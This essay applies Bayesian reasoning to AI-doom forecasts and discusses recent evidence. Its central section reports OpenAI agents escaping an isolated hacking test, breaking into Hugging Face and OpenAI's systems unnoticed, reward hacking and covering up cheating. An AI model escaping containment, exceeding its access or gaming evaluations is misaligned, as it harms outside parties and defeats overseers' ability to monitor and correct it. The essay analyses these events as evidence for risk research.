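Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which did not exist in 2023 but does now. Suppose somebody in 2023 was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart", and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their overall estimate should have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they said 18% because GPT-6 still felt remote, then jumped to 50% when they encountered it, their mistake was the 2023 estimate. Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. He had published a 5% estimate of doom by 2070 while giving a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist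 by then. This implied that he would put the chance of doom at only about 8% if such AI existed, and he realised that he would be much more worried than that.

It follows that a probability should have at most a 1 in x chance of ever growing x times as large. The same limit applies to the stakes in Shafer's bets. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the chance of AI doom at about one in five million. Somebody with that estimate should see no more than a 0.01% chance of ever meeting evidence that raises it 10,000 times, to 0.2%. Somebody who is 99.99% sure of doom should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, because their doubt would have to grow 100 times, from 0.01% to 1%.

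Worry can still rise predictably by a small amount. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which you are in a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so you put your risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile down the river will say so. When you pass that point and see no sign, your estimate should rise to 10%, but a jump to 50% would not be justified. Similarly, someone who expects advanced AI but thinks it will probably be harmless may become more worried as it gets closer, then less worried once it has arrived safely.

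The example works only if you can't hear how big the waterfall is before you reach it. Carlsmith doubts that AI is quite like this and expects at least some clues in advance. In 2023 he listed results that should reassure a sceptic as they came in, including slow, well-coordinated progress and no signs of deception or "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

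### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They were supposed to be isolated from each other and the internet during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of the about 1,200 agents took part. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the agents also hacked OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

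The breach is strong evidence for one kind of warning, that capable agents may escape a test and attack outsiders without anyone asking them to. Suppose such an event by mid-2026 had a 40% chance if AI companies' controls were poor and a 10% chance if they were good. Someone who had thought poor and good controls equally likely should now be 80% sure that they were poor. The failure to notice the breach also makes earlier months without reported breaches less reassuring. If OpenAI would have missed half of all such breaches, a month in which it reported none only doubled the odds that none had happened.

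The breach is much weaker evidence about whether AI will want to kill everyone. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them. That resembles reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues had named in 2025 as one of the most plausible future risks, because existing models already did it. They had also predicted a period in which AI could sometimes resist control but people could still notice and correct problems. The breach fits that prediction, although an outsider had to notice it. It also fits what Yudkowsky and Soares expect before AI becomes strong enough to win, so it probably does little to favour either theory over the other. But the years without deception or reward hacking that Carlsmith's sceptic was waiting for did not happen.

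Sceptics responded in different ways. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But it accepts that the agents broke instructions, attacked outside databases and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. That last point seems right, because a company whose database is under attack has the same problem whether or not the attacker has desires.

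Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, goes further in his interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, but considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. If he means one in a million, he should have been at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise his estimate to 1%. The breach doesn't prove him wrong, but a sceptic that confident should say which event, short of extinction, would raise the estimate that far.

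In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport answered Anthropic employees who had said that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Because they said only that it "could", critics cannot mark the warning right or wrong. Newport replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI, a much bolder claim that either company would refute by creating one. He also blames their attempts for present harm, so he can consistently treat the breach as serious.

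### Cyber levels and a biology trial

OpenAI publishes levels of dangerous capability at which it promises stronger safeguards. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated a model as "High" for cyberattacks for the first time. In September it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical". Here OpenAI said that a model had reached the level it had warned about, rather than moving its warning to more capable models after a safe outcome.

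That supports forecasts of rapid growth in hacking ability and counts against claims that the growth had stalled, although OpenAI was judging its own product. It doesn't show how often anyone will use the ability for a major attack. A year without such an attack wouldn't show this clearly either, because OpenAI restricts access to Astra's strongest cyber functions, and those restrictions may have prevented one. Singal reports that OpenAI has also decided not to release a newer model because of safety concerns, so the public may never find out whether that model would have been harmless.

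The most direct evidence on biology is reassuring, but it comes from older models. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work, and found no significant benefit. This is evidence against confident predictions that those models would turn beginners into competent biologists.

How much a null result rules out depends on how many people took part in the trial and how hard the work was. Suppose 5% of novices would succeed at a difficult procedure without AI. A trial with 75 people in each group would give a null result about 80% of the time if AI doubled that rate to 10%, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. A null result would therefore be only weak evidence against a doubling, but much stronger evidence against a rise to 50%.

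The result also covers only one group of people and one generation of models. Experts may need different help from novices, and newer models may give better help. Applying the result to the models of late 2026 means assuming how fast the benefit grows with capability, like inferring that a 50 mg dose is safe because a 20 mg dose was. A new trial would be far better than relying on that assumption.

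| Result | Warnings it supports | Warnings it weakens | Warnings it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Agents may escape tests and attack outsiders | None directly | Superintelligent AI will want to kill everyone |
| "Critical" cyber level | Hacking ability will grow quickly | Dangerous hacking ability is still many years away | Criminals will soon use AI for a catastrophic attack |
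| Null result in biology | None directly | Models of mid-2025 greatly help novices | Later models will help novices or experts |

### What published thresholds leave out

A good threshold should specify in advance what would confirm the warning and what would count against it. SB 1047 did the first part well. Its definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes by loosely supervised AI. The definition included other equally grave harms and excluded harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

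The bill also addressed near misses by defining a "safety incident" to include a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The breach of Hugging Face would probably have qualified if the bill had become law and covered the models involved, although nothing known about the breach comes close to critical harm.

The bill did not say how likely a model trained with more than 10^26 operations was to cause such harm. It also gave no date or higher computing level by which a lack of harm should reassure people, and from 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold. So nobody could have called the warning behind the bill a failure, however many models passed the threshold safely. Training operations may also be the wrong quantity to watch, as the size of a single dose was in Rennes. A model can be harmless as one chatbot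 but dangerous as 1,200 agents working together, even though the number of operations used to train it is the same.

OpenAI's levels are easier to test in one respect, because an outsider with access could show that a model can't do what "Critical" implies. That would refute the company's claim about the model's ability, but it wouldn't test the claim that such ability leads to disaster, since the level comes with no forecast of how often disaster would follow.

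Before each release at the "Critical" level, OpenAI could publish the probability it assigns to a cyberattack with that model causing $500 million of damage within a year, given the planned safeguards. If it published 20% and no such attack occurred, the result would favor a forecast of no risk over OpenAI's by only 1.25 to 1. After 14 such forecasts and no such attack, the ratio would be more than 20 to 1.
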